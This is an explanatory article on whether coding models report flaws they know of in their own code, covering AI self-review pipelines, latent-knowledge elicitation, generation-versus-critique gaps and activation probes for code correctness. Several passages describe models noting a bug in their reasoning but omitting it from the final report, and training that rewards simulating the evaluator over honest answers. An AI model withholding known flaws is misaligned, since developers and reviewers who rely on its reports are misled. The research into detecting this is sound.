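# Whether AI models report the flaws they know of in their own code, and what this means for AI code review

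## What does it mean for a model to be aware of a flaw in its code?

A coding model is a language model that developers use to write and change software. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text and code to continue the text it receives. When a coding model makes a mistake, it sometimes also has information that something is wrong. This information may be in the numbers it computes while writing, in its working notes, or in the answer it gives if somebody asks. The model can still hand over the code without a warning. This matters for code review because the same model now often checks the code too.

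A flaw is anything in the code that makes it wrong or unsafe by the standard of the task, whether or not a test catches it. A model is aware of a flaw if it has information about the flaw that it could use. Evidence of this can come from the numbers the model computes internally, its choices or its words. Calling a model aware in this sense does not imply that it is conscious.

### From request to merge

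A developer describes a task, such as splitting a long list of orders into pages. The model, acting as the generator, reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and writes a final report, which is a short summary of what it did. The change then becomes a pull request on a site such as GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change with a description, which others can comment on before somebody merges it into the shared code. The diff is the list of lines added and removed.

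Besides the code and the final report, there are two other records, the model's activations and its chain of thought. Activations are the many thousands of numbers that the model computes, layer after layer, for each small piece of text before it produces the next one. Researchers who can run the model on their own machines can record them, but ordinary users can't. The chain of thought is the text that many models write before answering, in more or less ordinary words. Some products show it in full, while others shorten or hide it.

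The reviewer is the model or role that looks for flaws. According to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's coding product Codex uses "the same underlying model with different tasks" for the generator and the reviewer. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide for companies that want to run their own reviewer, gives instructions that describe the change as the work of "another engineer". The reviewer receives those instructions, the names of the changed files and the diff, but not the generator's chain of thought. It can also read the rest of the code. It returns a list of findings, a verdict on whether the patch is correct, and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

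*Code Review* describes Anthropic's version, in which several agents (copies of the model that can use tools) check the change in parallel, each for a different class of problem. A further step then tries to remove false findings. If no findings remain, the pull request shows a note that the review detected no issues.

Such arrangements are common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the figure deserves some caution. Using work records, Chen and Stratton of Harvard found that 80% of the companies in their sample used some AI tool for review in March 2026, but that agents wrote only 23.3% of the review comments (summarised in UA.News' *AI agents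 increased code volume, not software releases*).

A person usually decides whether to merge a change, though there are more exceptions than a year ago. When Anthropic launched its reviewer in March 2026, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* called approval "still a human call". By September, administrators could let GitHub's Copilot submit approvals that count toward a project's merge rules, though the setting is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Anthropic's team for Claude Code, its coding agent, has gone further. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, which describes an Anthropic post from October 2026, a classifier sorts each change by risk. Low-risk changes need no human approval once the automated checks pass, medium-risk changes need one approval, and high-risk changes need two. Claude writes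 about 90% of that product's code.

### Misses and false alarms

Recall is the share of real flaws that a reviewer reports, and the miss rate is the share it misses. A reviewer that reports 67 of 100 real flaws has a recall of 67% and a miss rate of 33%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound code that the reviewer flags as flawed.

Vendors often also publish precision, which is the share of the reviewer's comments that point to a real problem. The false alarm rate has a different denominator, because it is the share of sound code that the reviewer flags. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) gives GitHub's own figures for three tiers of its reviewer. The most thorough tier caught an estimated 67% of issues in GitHub's tests. The middle tier had the best precision, at 75%, so about a quarter of its comments did not point to a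 real problem. Calculating its false alarm rate would also require knowing how much sound code it read.

Recall and precision pull against each other. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall, because developers stop using a reviewer that cries wolf. They want each comment to be worth its cost, which they express as

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm),

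where P is a probability and C a cost: the harm that a correct comment averts, the time a person spends checking the comment, and the damage from a wrong one. A finding that is probably right can still fall below zero on this sum if the bug is minor and the checking is slow. Silence from a reviewer therefore doesn't always mean that it found nothing. In GitHub's cheapest tier, four reviewers vote on what to publish, and a bug that only one of them spots can drop out.

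### One wrong division, four cases

Take a function that works out how many pages a list needs:

```python
def page_count(total, size):
    return total // size
```

In Python, `//` divides and discards the remainder. With 100 items at 10 per page, the function correctly returns 10. With 101 items it also returns 10, so the site leaves out the last item. A list of 7 items gets no page at all. Rounding up fixes this, for instance with `(total + size - 1) // size`, which for 101 items gives 110 // 10, or 11.

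Suppose that the project's only test uses 100 items. The test passes, and the generator's final report reads: "Added pagination. All tests pass." Both sentences are true. Behind them, the model could be in any of four conditions:

- (a) Nothing in the model marks the error.
- (b) Its activations carry a signal that the function is wrong, but nothing it writes or does makes use of that signal.
- (c) It names the error once somebody asks, and not before.
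- (d) It notes the error in its chain of thought and leaves it out of the final report.

The categories are ordered by where information about the flaw appears: nowhere, in the model's activations, in its answer when asked, or in its own notes. A model that wrote about the flaw in its notes would probably also name it if asked, so it makes sense to sort each instance by the last category that applies.

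Case (d) is the easiest to establish if the chain of thought is available. A reader can compare it with the final report and look for a line such as "this drops a partial last page, but the test only covers 100 items". The absence of such a line is only weak evidence that the model lacked the information, because a model computes a great deal that it never puts into words.

For case (c), a researcher opens a new session, shows the model the function and asks whether anything is wrong with it. The researcher also needs to ask the same question about the repaired function, as a control. A model that warns of a possible rounding error both times has a high false alarm rate and has shown no sign that it can tell the two versions apart. The wording of the question matters too. "What happens with 101 items?" reveals most of the flaw and leaves the model only the division to do. Even if the model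 flags only the flawed version in response to a neutral question, it may have had the information while writing the code or worked it out only when asked. This difference hardly matters for deciding whether to ask, but it matters a lot for explaining why the first report left the flaw out.

Testing for case (b) requires access to the model's activations. The researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from the activations, on many other functions that she already knows to be right or wrong. She then applies it to pairs like `page_count` and its repaired version. If the probe can tell the two versions apart while the model, asked directly, calls both correct, the activations contain information missing from its answers. The test needs many such pairs, because a probe would get half of them right by chance. The probe might also be detecting a feature that merely tends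 to accompany wrong code, and only experiments can show how well probes work on real programs.

Researchers can only infer case (a) by elimination, when the probe, the questions and the chain of thought all reveal no sign of the error. Each of these results could have another explanation, such as a poor probe or a badly worded question, so "nothing marks the error" always means "no method so far has found a mark". Showing that the model can explain integer division in Python generally doesn't help either, because it may know the rule without connecting it to this function.

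Elicitation is any method of getting a model to state what it knows, from a plain question to special training. In cases (b), (c) and (d), the model has some information about the flaw to elicit, and researchers can then measure the gap between what it has and what it reports. In case (a) there is no gap, because the model has no information about the flaw to report.

### The same report, different remedies

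A person who reads only the final report can't tell case (a) from case (d), because both have the same text, "Added pagination. All tests pass.", and the same diff. Many people are close to that position. In the survey that Kerner reported, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. However, 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests, which `page_count` does.

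If nothing in the model marks the error, fixing it requires information from an outside source, such as a test with 101 items, a more capable generator, a reviewer with different blind spots, or a person who works through the arithmetic. Asking the generator to be more forthcoming won't help. Training it to admit more flaws could make matters worse, because a model that can't tell which of its functions are wrong can only get the reward by adding warnings indiscriminately, which raises the false alarm rate.

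If the model noted the error but left it out of its report, the information already exists and only has to reach somebody. A developer can read the chain of thought or require the final report to list known problems, and a company can change what training rewards. Making the generator more capable does not by itself solve the problem, because it may notice more flaws and omit more. A separate AI reviewer helps only by finding the flaw a second time. Under the setup in OpenAI's guide, the generator's note about the partial last page stays in the first session, and the reviewer starts from the diff.

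### Eliciting latent knowledge

The general problem is older than today's coding agents. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit research group Alignment Research Center, asks how to get a model to report what it knows when the people training it can't check the answer. Its example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's defences and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. To predict that image correctly, the model must in some sense represent the tampering, but the people watching see only a diamond on the screen. They want to ask the model whether the diamond is still there and get an answer that draws on everything it represents.

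The obvious method is to train the model on questions that people can answer with confidence and hope that the honesty carries over to harder ones. But two different ways of answering earn full marks in that training. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, puts what the model represents into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the visible evidence and gives that as the answer. The two give identical answers wherever the person judges correctly, so the training signal can't separate them. They differ only where the person would be fooled, and those are the cases where the model's answer is needed. If the checker makes mistakes during training, the training favors the simulator, because only answers that repeat those mistakes are rewarded.

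*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this mathematically. In one of its examples, a model learns to label code snippets as correct or incorrect from labels supplied by a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say, because the training data fits both. The two predictions differ only on code with failures too subtle for the engineer to notice.

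Under their definitions, an answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the model's picture of the world. If a model in case (a) is asked whether `page_count` is correct and says "yes", its answer is honest but false. The same answer is dishonest from a model that has just noted the dropped remainder. Training can reward truth wherever someone can check it, but it cannot directly reward honesty, because the trainer can't see the model's picture of the world either.

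Friedl and colleagues prove two results about such training. If the evaluator makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every model that gets the best possible feedback from the evaluator ends up simulating the evaluator. For example, an engineer who regularly overlooks dropped remainders, and marks functions like `page_count` as correct, would teach the model to simulate the engineer. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a model that simulates the evaluator when the training method depends only on behaviour and doesn't favour any one of several equally capable models.

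The second result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often real training goes wrong. It also doesn't cover methods that look inside the model, which is one reason researchers are interested in probes. The proofs also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables. Christiano and colleagues considered this assumption the hard part in general, but it seems harmless for a missing last page, since "item 101 never appears" means the same thing to the model and its developers.

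The page-count error is a poor example of the 2021 problem in one respect, because anyone can check it by running the function with 101 items. This also makes such errors useful for research, since an experimenter who already knows which functions are wrong can compare a model's activations, answers and reports with the truth. For a subtle security hole in a large system, there may be no known answer to compare against, and whoever trains the model to report it has to rely on a checker who might also miss it.

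## How is the gap between knowing about a flaw and reporting it measured?

Researchers have two formal ways to measure this gap. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) compares how well a model writes answers, judges them and explains what is wrong with them. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model's outputs reveal with what a probe can read from its activations. Neither paper ran experiments on code, so their measures need some adapting for code review.

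### Writing, judging and explaining

Saunders and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, trained each of their models to do all three jobs. They expected that any mistake a model "knows about" when it answers would then also be available to it when it criticises. They score the three jobs on one scale:

- G (generation) is the average quality of an answer the model writes.
- D (discrimination) is the quality that results when the model writes several answers to the same question and keeps the one it rates least likely to contain a flaw.
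- C (critique) is the quality that results when the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the problem is, and the answer with the least serious problem wins.

In the main experiments the model chose between two answers. Its rating for D came from the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether an answer had flaws. Each gap has a two-letter name, and its size is the amount by which the second letter's score exceeds the first:

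GD gap = D − G

GC gap = C − G

CD gap = D − C

The last one is easy to get backwards. A positive CD gap means that the model's verdicts work better than its critiques.

In an invented case with 100 programming tasks, G solves 50, D solves 70 and C solves 60. The GD gap is 20 points, which means the model can recognise more correct programs than it produces. The CD gap is 10 points, which means it can recognise more than it can explain. The GC gap is also 10 points.

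If each draft has an independent 50% chance of being right, then of 100 pairs, about 25 contain two right drafts, 25 contain two wrong ones, and 50 contain one of each. The choice only matters in the 50 mixed pairs. Choosing at random gets about 25 of those right, for a total of 50. The total of 70 reached with the model's verdicts therefore implies 45 right choices in the mixed pairs, and the 60 reached with its critiques implies 35. Even a perfect judge would reach only 75, because both drafts are wrong in the other 25 pairs.

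For code review, the GD gap is how much the model that wrote the code could add as a reviewer through its verdicts alone. If the gap is zero, asking the model to choose between its drafts is no better than tossing a coin. The GC gap is what a person gains by reading the model's comments and acting on the valid ones. The CD gap is the part of the model's judgement that never reaches that person as a usable comment. The reviewer in OpenAI's guide returns both a verdict and a list of findings, and a developer who reads only the findings would lose those 10 points.

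None of these numbers measures how often a reviewer would miss a flaw. A real reviewer usually gets one diff, with no second draft to compare it with. Suppose a model puts the chance of a flaw at 2% for a sound draft and 9% for a flawed one. It ranks the pair correctly but would still approve both drafts if it saw them separately. Saunders and colleagues chose comparisons partly because they don't depend on a model's threshold for calling a draft bad. As a result, a model can have a large GD gap and still never report anything as a reviewer.

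### The 2022 results

The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the critique was that the answer placed the story in a medieval kingdom when it was set in a video game. The dataset had over 6,000 questions with summaries, on more than 2,000 passages.

Saunders and colleagues also used four synthetic tasks, where a program could check both answers and critiques. The models added six-digit numbers, alphabetized words, answered sets of reading-comprehension questions from the RACE dataset, and solved 3-SAT problems, which means finding true or false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. The five pre-trained models differed in more than size, so the paper orders them by their prediction error after training and gives no parameter counts.

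The GD and GC gaps were positive except where a model couldn't do the task at all. The CD gap was positive for summaries and 3-SAT, and negative for addition, alphabetizing and RACE. On summaries it stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. On most of the synthetic tasks it may have shrunk as models improved, while RACE showed the opposite trend. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, but there was no clear sign that the gap between critiques and verdicts was closing. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate".

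In their paper's appendix, Saunders and colleagues attribute negative CD gaps, where a model seems able to explain flaws it can't detect, to the person or program that validates the critiques. The model had to write a critique of every answer, including perfect ones. If it sees two sums, one correct and one with a wrong digit, and claims an error in each, the checker does the arithmetic and accepts only the claim about the wrong sum. This exposes the error even if the model would have rated both claims equally likely to be valid, whereas D includes no outside check. Saunders and colleagues propose a fairer variant in which the model's own rating of each critique replaces that check. They suspected that it would score below D on the three tasks with negative gaps, but didn't investigate. They also point out that writing a critique could help a model work out whether an answer is wrong, much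 as a chain of thought does.

The outside check matters for code review because a developer often has to do that checking. A reviewer that posts ten guesses, one of them right, could do well on a measure like C if somebody checks all ten. C doesn't count the effort of checking, which Trębacz and colleagues include in their formula for whether a comment is worth posting. More guesses did help on summaries in 2022, when people who saw eight critiques of each answer chose better than people who saw one, but they still seemed to fall short of the model's own verdicts.

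The positive gap on summaries has its own problems, because G, D and C all depend on human judgements, and people missed some flaws. They found something to criticise in 54% of the model's answers without assistance, and in 78% when they were shown the model's critiques.

A model can also judge an answer correctly without noticing its flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model could recognise a particular human contributor's writing style and guess that this person's answers tend to be poor. In code, careless variable names might give a similar clue. A model that marks `page_count` down for its style would improve its D score without having any information about the dropped remainder.

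### Has anyone repeated this on code?

The 2022 models are several generations old and were trained only to imitate human examples, without the reinforcement learning that later models receive. Saunders and colleagues suggested coding as a good next subject, but no one seems to have repeated the full comparison of G, D and C on code. Newer papers measure parts of it, mostly the difference between D and G.

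*Beyond the Verdict* (October 2026) comes close to measuring the GD gap. It tests an AI judge called Arbiter on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. A 30-billion-parameter model wrote 64 programs for each problem. Picking one at random solved 66.2% of the problems, Arbiter's choice solved 82.6%, and a perfect choice would have solved 86.3%. Arbiter therefore gained about 16 of the 20 percentage points available. This is a GD gap in the original sense only if the same model writes and judges the programs. With a different judge, the number also reflects that judge's own abilities.

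*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) uses the same model to write and check the programs. The model writes several programs, predicts what each would output on the public test cases, and picks the one whose predictions match the most expected outputs. Success shows only that the model can trace a program, because the test cases supply the input that reveals a flaw, as a question about 101 items does, and also the expected answer.

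Tests written by a model are closer to critiques, because a failing test shows what is wrong in a form that a computer can check. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) used such tests to choose among up to 500 programs per task from a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The tests often failed to separate right programs from wrong ones, especially on one benchmark. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter test writer with a 32-billion-parameter one changed accuracy by only 0.5 and 1.2 percentage points on two sets of short Python exercises. The main problem appeared to be that the tests did not cover the behaviour that distinguished the programs, just as a test with exactly 100 items does not for `page_count`. A model could write tests that miss a flaw in this way whether or not it was aware of the flaw.

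The GD gap also varies a good deal outside code. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) found that choosing among a model's answers typically beat taking a single one, including when the model itself chose. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), however, found that strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own solutions, and that models checking their own work leaned towards accepting wrong answers. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a robust gap for factual questions, but only at certain levels of exposure to the facts in training. It seems unwise to assume that a GD gap measured on one model or task holds for another.

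### Hidden knowledge

G, D and C all depend on what a model outputs. They can't detect case (b), which Gekhman and colleagues' definition covers.

They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Take a question q with a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and pair each correct answer with each wrong one. A scorer S uses information from the model to give every answer a number. The model's knowledge of q according to S is

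K(q, S) = (pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (all pairs).

A score of 1 means every pair is in the right order, and random scores would give about 0.5. The full definition also averages over different phrasings of the question, though the experiment used one phrasing each.

An external scorer may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs. An internal scorer may use the activations as well. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of questions if some internal scorer T satisfies

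average K(T) > highest average K(S) of any external scorer S + Δ,

where Δ is a margin that rules out statistical noise.

One question in the study asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. There were two correct and four wrong candidate answers, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that Google's Gemma model would write them put the correct answer first in three of the eight pairs, so K was 0.375. Asking Gemma whether each answer was correct, and ranking them by the probability that it would say "correct", raised K to 0.625. A probe on its activations ranked all eight pairs correctly. Yet "Volvo Buses" didn't appear once among 1,000 answers sampled from the model.

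The study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Gemma) and about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and had another model label them all. They tried three external scorers: the model's probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and its probability of calling the answer correct when asked. The internal scorer was a linear probe trained on 2,000 separate questions.

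The probe beat the best external scorer for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Because the gap is relative, a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. In practice, letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, partly because the correct answer was often not in the sample.

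All of this concerned facts, not code. A model either learned who makes the B58 from its training text or didn't, but it may have to trace a program step by step to find a bug. Code is also harder to label correctly, because a weak test suite would pass `page_count` despite its bug.

### Is the knowledge really hidden?

The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external scorer, but an experiment can only try a few. Someone may later find a better way to use the outputs, which would show that some of the knowledge counted as hidden could be recovered from them.

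Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) make this objection in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises. It answered "yes" every time. A probe could rank a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96% of the time, but the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. Much of the hidden knowledge the probe seemed to reveal was therefore already present in the model's output scores. The scores for invalid conclusions were lower, but never low enough to produce a "no". Moving the cut-off for answering "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage in ranking was less than one percentage point.

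A code reviewer with this fault would approve all code, but with slightly less confidence when the code was flawed. Its miss rate would be 100%, but anyone with access to its output probabilities could use them to find many of the flaws it missed, without a probe.

A misplaced cut-off can't explain the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, though, because their measure depends only on the order of the scores, and one of their external scorers already used the probabilities of the two verdicts. One possible explanation is the difference between recalling facts and checking logic. Another is the wording of the question. Gekhman and colleagues had the models answer with the letters A and B, and Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letter labels could almost completely reverse a model's ranking. The letters can't have had that large an effect in the fact experiments, where the scorer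 that used them was consistently the best of the three external ones, but they could still have made the outputs look less informative than they were.

Villuri and colleagues also found that, for answers a model writes itself, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. A probe that separates good code from bad should therefore be compared with predictions based on the code's visible features before its success is treated as evidence of hidden knowledge.

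### Three ways for a critique to fail

Even when a model's verdict on `page_count` is right, its critique may fail to persuade the judge for different reasons. The model may have withheld the flaw, suggesting a better variable name when it could have named the dropped remainder. It may have been unable to explain the problem, and written something like "the boundary handling looks off". Or it may have explained integer division well to a judge who didn't understand it. C falls by the same amount in all three cases. Gekhman and colleagues' measure can't distinguish them either, because it compares rankings and doesn't use explanations.

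Saunders and colleagues required the model to write a critique, so it couldn't stay silent, but it could still raise only trivial points. For one of the randomly chosen summaries in their appendix, all five critiques concern the spelling of the word "principals". Some later scoring methods measure D but report it as C. *RealCritic* (2025) describes a benchmark that counts a critique as high quality whenever its verdict is correct, so a model could call `page_count` wrong for an invented reason and get full marks.

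An experimenter has to change one thing at a time to separate the three explanations. Swapping in a better judge tests whether the judge was the problem. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) suggests that judging a critique is often fairly easy. In its tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old, weak model, answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but 95.3% of its verdicts on critiques matched those of the much stronger GPT-5.4. Agreement with a stronger model doesn't prove that a verdict is right, and a claim about a large codebase may be harder to check than a critique in a benchmark.

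Two benchmarks measure withholding with the comparison that establishes case (d). *MMPCBench* (2026) gave five models flawed inputs and compared the problems they identified in their reasoning with those they reported in their final responses. On average, the responses omitted 46% of the problems identified in the reasoning. The models were about equally good at noticing errors but differed much more in reporting them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's error-detection score fell from 0.51 in its reasoning to 0.40 in its response, while GLM-4.6V's fell from 0.42 to 0.16. *RPCBench* (2026), which used recommendation requests with faulty premises, found withholding in 6,625 of 31,172 responses, or about 21%.

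In these cases the model had already put the problem into words, so it probably did not omit the problem because it was unable to explain it. But both benchmarks gave the model flawed material, and a model may treat its own code differently. For flaws that never appear in the chain of thought, one could train a model to report more flaws and measure the increase, but the training might also teach it to find flaws it had previously missed.

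## Do a model's activations show that its code is wrong?

Some flaws never appear in a model's notes or answers, so any evidence that the model had information about them has to come from its activations. Several research groups have built probes for code, many of which separate correct programs from incorrect ones better than chance. It is much less clear whether the probes respond to the flaw itself or to something that tends to come with it, such as a hard task or a different author.

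### How to build a correctness probe

The pieces of text for which a model computes its activations, layer by layer, are called tokens. They are words or parts of words. The 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, an open coding model, has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token at each. The simplest probe is a direction in this space of numbers, and a researcher can find one in five steps:

1. She collects programming tasks for which she has one solution that passes the tests and one that fails. `page_count` and its repaired version would make one such pair.
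2. She shows the model each task with each solution and records the activations at a chosen token. This is often the last one, because by then the model has processed the whole program.
3. At each layer, she averages the activations for the right programs, does the same for the wrong ones, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is the direction v.
4. She tries the directions on a second set of tasks and keeps the layer that works best.
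5. She scores programs for a third set of tasks, which played no part in the earlier steps.

The score of a program with activations h is

score = (h · v) / |v|,

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |v| is the length of v. Suppose that each token had only two activations, and that right programs averaged (3, 1) and wrong ones (1, 1). The direction would be (2, 0), so only the first number would count. A new program at (2.5, 4) would score 2.5 and one at (1.5, 0) would score 1.5, so the probe would rank the first one higher. To call either of them wrong, the researcher would also need a cut-off.

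A common alternative to step 3 is to take the difference within each pair and find the direction along which these differences vary most (the first principal component). This can miss correctness if the pairs vary more in length or formatting than in correctness. Subtracting averages avoids this problem, but it mixes correctness with any other systematic difference between the two groups.

### One right program among four

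In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) used the principal-component method on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Mistral, Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeLlama and OpenCoder). The tasks came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 tasks that call external software libraries. Each task had four candidate programs: the benchmark's solution and three failed attempts by other language models. The probe had to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

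One HumanEval task asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list. Python counts positions from zero, so for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 5 + 7, or 12. One incorrect program checks the odd positions instead and returns 1. The direction in CodeLlama's activations favoured the correct program, even though the model assigned the incorrect one a higher probability and its stated confidence didn't favour the correct one.

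The same was true on average. On BigCodeBench, directions fitted on other tasks from the same benchmark picked the right program 50% to 56% of the time, depending on the model. Picking by output probability, meaning the program the model was most likely to write, was right only 5% to 6% of the time. Picking by the model's stated confidence, given on a seven-step scale or as "True" or "False", was right 24% to 41% of the time. On HumanEval, the directions were right 41% to 61% of the time, compared with 21% to 37% for output probability and 7% to 41% for stated confidence.

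Output probability scored 5%, below the 25% expected by chance, so it tended to favour the wrong programs. This is likely because of where the programs came from. The right one was always from the benchmark and the wrong ones were always written by language models, and a language model may well assign higher probability to code written by other language models. If so, the probe could have learned to tell benchmark code from model-written code, and chosen the right program without any information about what the programs do.

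### Judging code as the model writes it

*Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier probe that doesn't have this problem. The probe, OPENIA, is a small neural network that reads a model's activations at the last token of the model's answer. The researchers tested it on five coding models from the DeepSeek Coder, Code Llama and Magicoder families, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and OPENIA judged them one at a time, as a reviewer would have to.

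OPENIA correctly classified 73% to 79% of programs for unseen tasks when it had trained on similar tasks. When it was trained on MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, and tested on HumanEval, its accuracy fell to between 56% and 69%. For two of the five models, calling every program correct would have been more accurate. For instance, 79% of DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's programs for HumanEval were correct, but OPENIA classified only 65% of that model's programs correctly. Part of the drop came from a change in the wording of the prompts, which also affects the activations.

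OPENIA's accuracy was higher, between 75% and 86%, on DevEval, where the model completes a function inside an existing project. A rule that rejected every program would have done about as well, because between 75% and 88% of the programs were wrong.

Results across programming languages were more encouraging. Bui and colleagues trained OPENIA on seven of eight languages and tested it on the one left out. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.75, compared with 0.68 for a classifier that read only the finished code. Its score was among the lowest on Python, at 0.67, and highest on TypeScript, at 0.88.

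Because OPENIA assesses programs for different tasks, it can score well by detecting which tasks are hard, and one result suggests that it does. With Magicoder's last layer, its F1 score stayed between 0.74 and 0.78 whichever of four tokens it read, including the first token of the answer, when the model had not yet written any code. The activations might already reflect a plan for a flawed solution, but an estimate of the task's difficulty seems a simpler explanation. A probe that detects difficulty could help a developer decide which tasks deserve a careful review, but it couldn't show whether a particular `page_count` drops the last page.

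Bui and colleagues also gave the programs to o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. On HumanEval, it judged 93% to 97% of them correctly, far more than the OPENIA probe did. HumanEval is old and public, so o4-mini may have been trained on its solutions. On DevEval, o4-mini beat the probe for only one of the five models. Still, for short functions, having a stronger model review the code worked better than probing the weaker model's activations.

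### Ranking a model's own attempts

A fair test would compare programs that one model wrote for the same task, so that the probe can't rely on differences in difficulty or authorship. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues also ran this test. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers used the probe to choose one. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which the chosen program was correct.

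| Benchmark and model | Random choice | Output probability | Direction from the same benchmark | Direction from synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Mistral | 38.0 | 33.9 | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| HumanEval, Qwen | 64.5 | 80.2 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama | 35.5 | 39.7 | 35.5 | 31.4 |
| HumanEval, OpenCoder | 76.9 | 76.0 | 63.6 | 80.2 |
| BigCodeBench, Mistral | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
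| BigCodeBench, Qwen | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| BigCodeBench, CodeLlama | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| BigCodeBench, OpenCoder | 7.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 8.4 |

Most of the advantage disappeared. The directions fitted on BigCodeBench, which had picked the right program more than half the time in the four-way test, now did worse than random choice for every model. The best result was Qwen's 85.1% on HumanEval, but Qwen got the same score with a single attempt when the researchers set it to stay close to its most probable output. Few of the differences were statistically significant. On BigCodeBench, the models also solved so few tasks that there was often no correct program to pick.

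Directions from synthetic pairs performed somewhat better. A Llama model had invented 20 tasks and written both the right and the wrong solution to each, so differences in authorship couldn't affect these directions. One would expect this advantage if the benchmark directions partly reflected who wrote the code.

### Which choices matter

In August 2026, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues returned to the same four models and two benchmarks in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. They tried 576 combinations of settings, varying the method for finding the direction, the token, the wording around the code and the source of the training pairs.

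Subtracting averages instead of using principal components was the only choice that was consistently better. The best place to read the activations depended on the benchmark. With neutral wording, averaging over all the tokens of the program gave 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, against 48% to 54% for the last token alone. On HumanEval the last token was better, at 65% to 75% against 50% to 64%. In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) had already found that the best layer and token differ from model to model. Their probe, AutoProbe, therefore learns how much weight to give each of several layers and tokens. Its accuracy at detecting insecure code was up to 18% higher than OPENIA's.

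The source of the pairs mattered most on BigCodeBench, where it accounted for 75% of the variation in accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that ordinary pairs differ in too many ways. For example, the correct program might use a one-line expression and short variable names, while the wrong one uses a loop and longer names. So they built new pairs by making a single edit to correct programs, such as changing `a + b` to `a - b`, and keeping the edited copies that failed the tests. The flawed `page_count` and its repair differ in a similar way.

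A direction fitted on these pairs separated unseen pairs of the same kind with 83.3% accuracy on BigCodeBench and 71.6% on HumanEval. The next table compares it with directions from other sources at picking one right program out of four. MBPP+ is a version of MBPP with more tests. All the figures are averages over the four models and several settings, and chance is again 25%.

| Source of the pairs | Where the wrong programs came from | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
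|---|---|---|---|
| The same benchmark | Other language models | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| MBPP+ | GPT-4 | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Synthetic tasks | The model that wrote the right ones | 21.5% | 42.6% |
| Single edits | The right program, with one fault | 19.6% | 47.6% |

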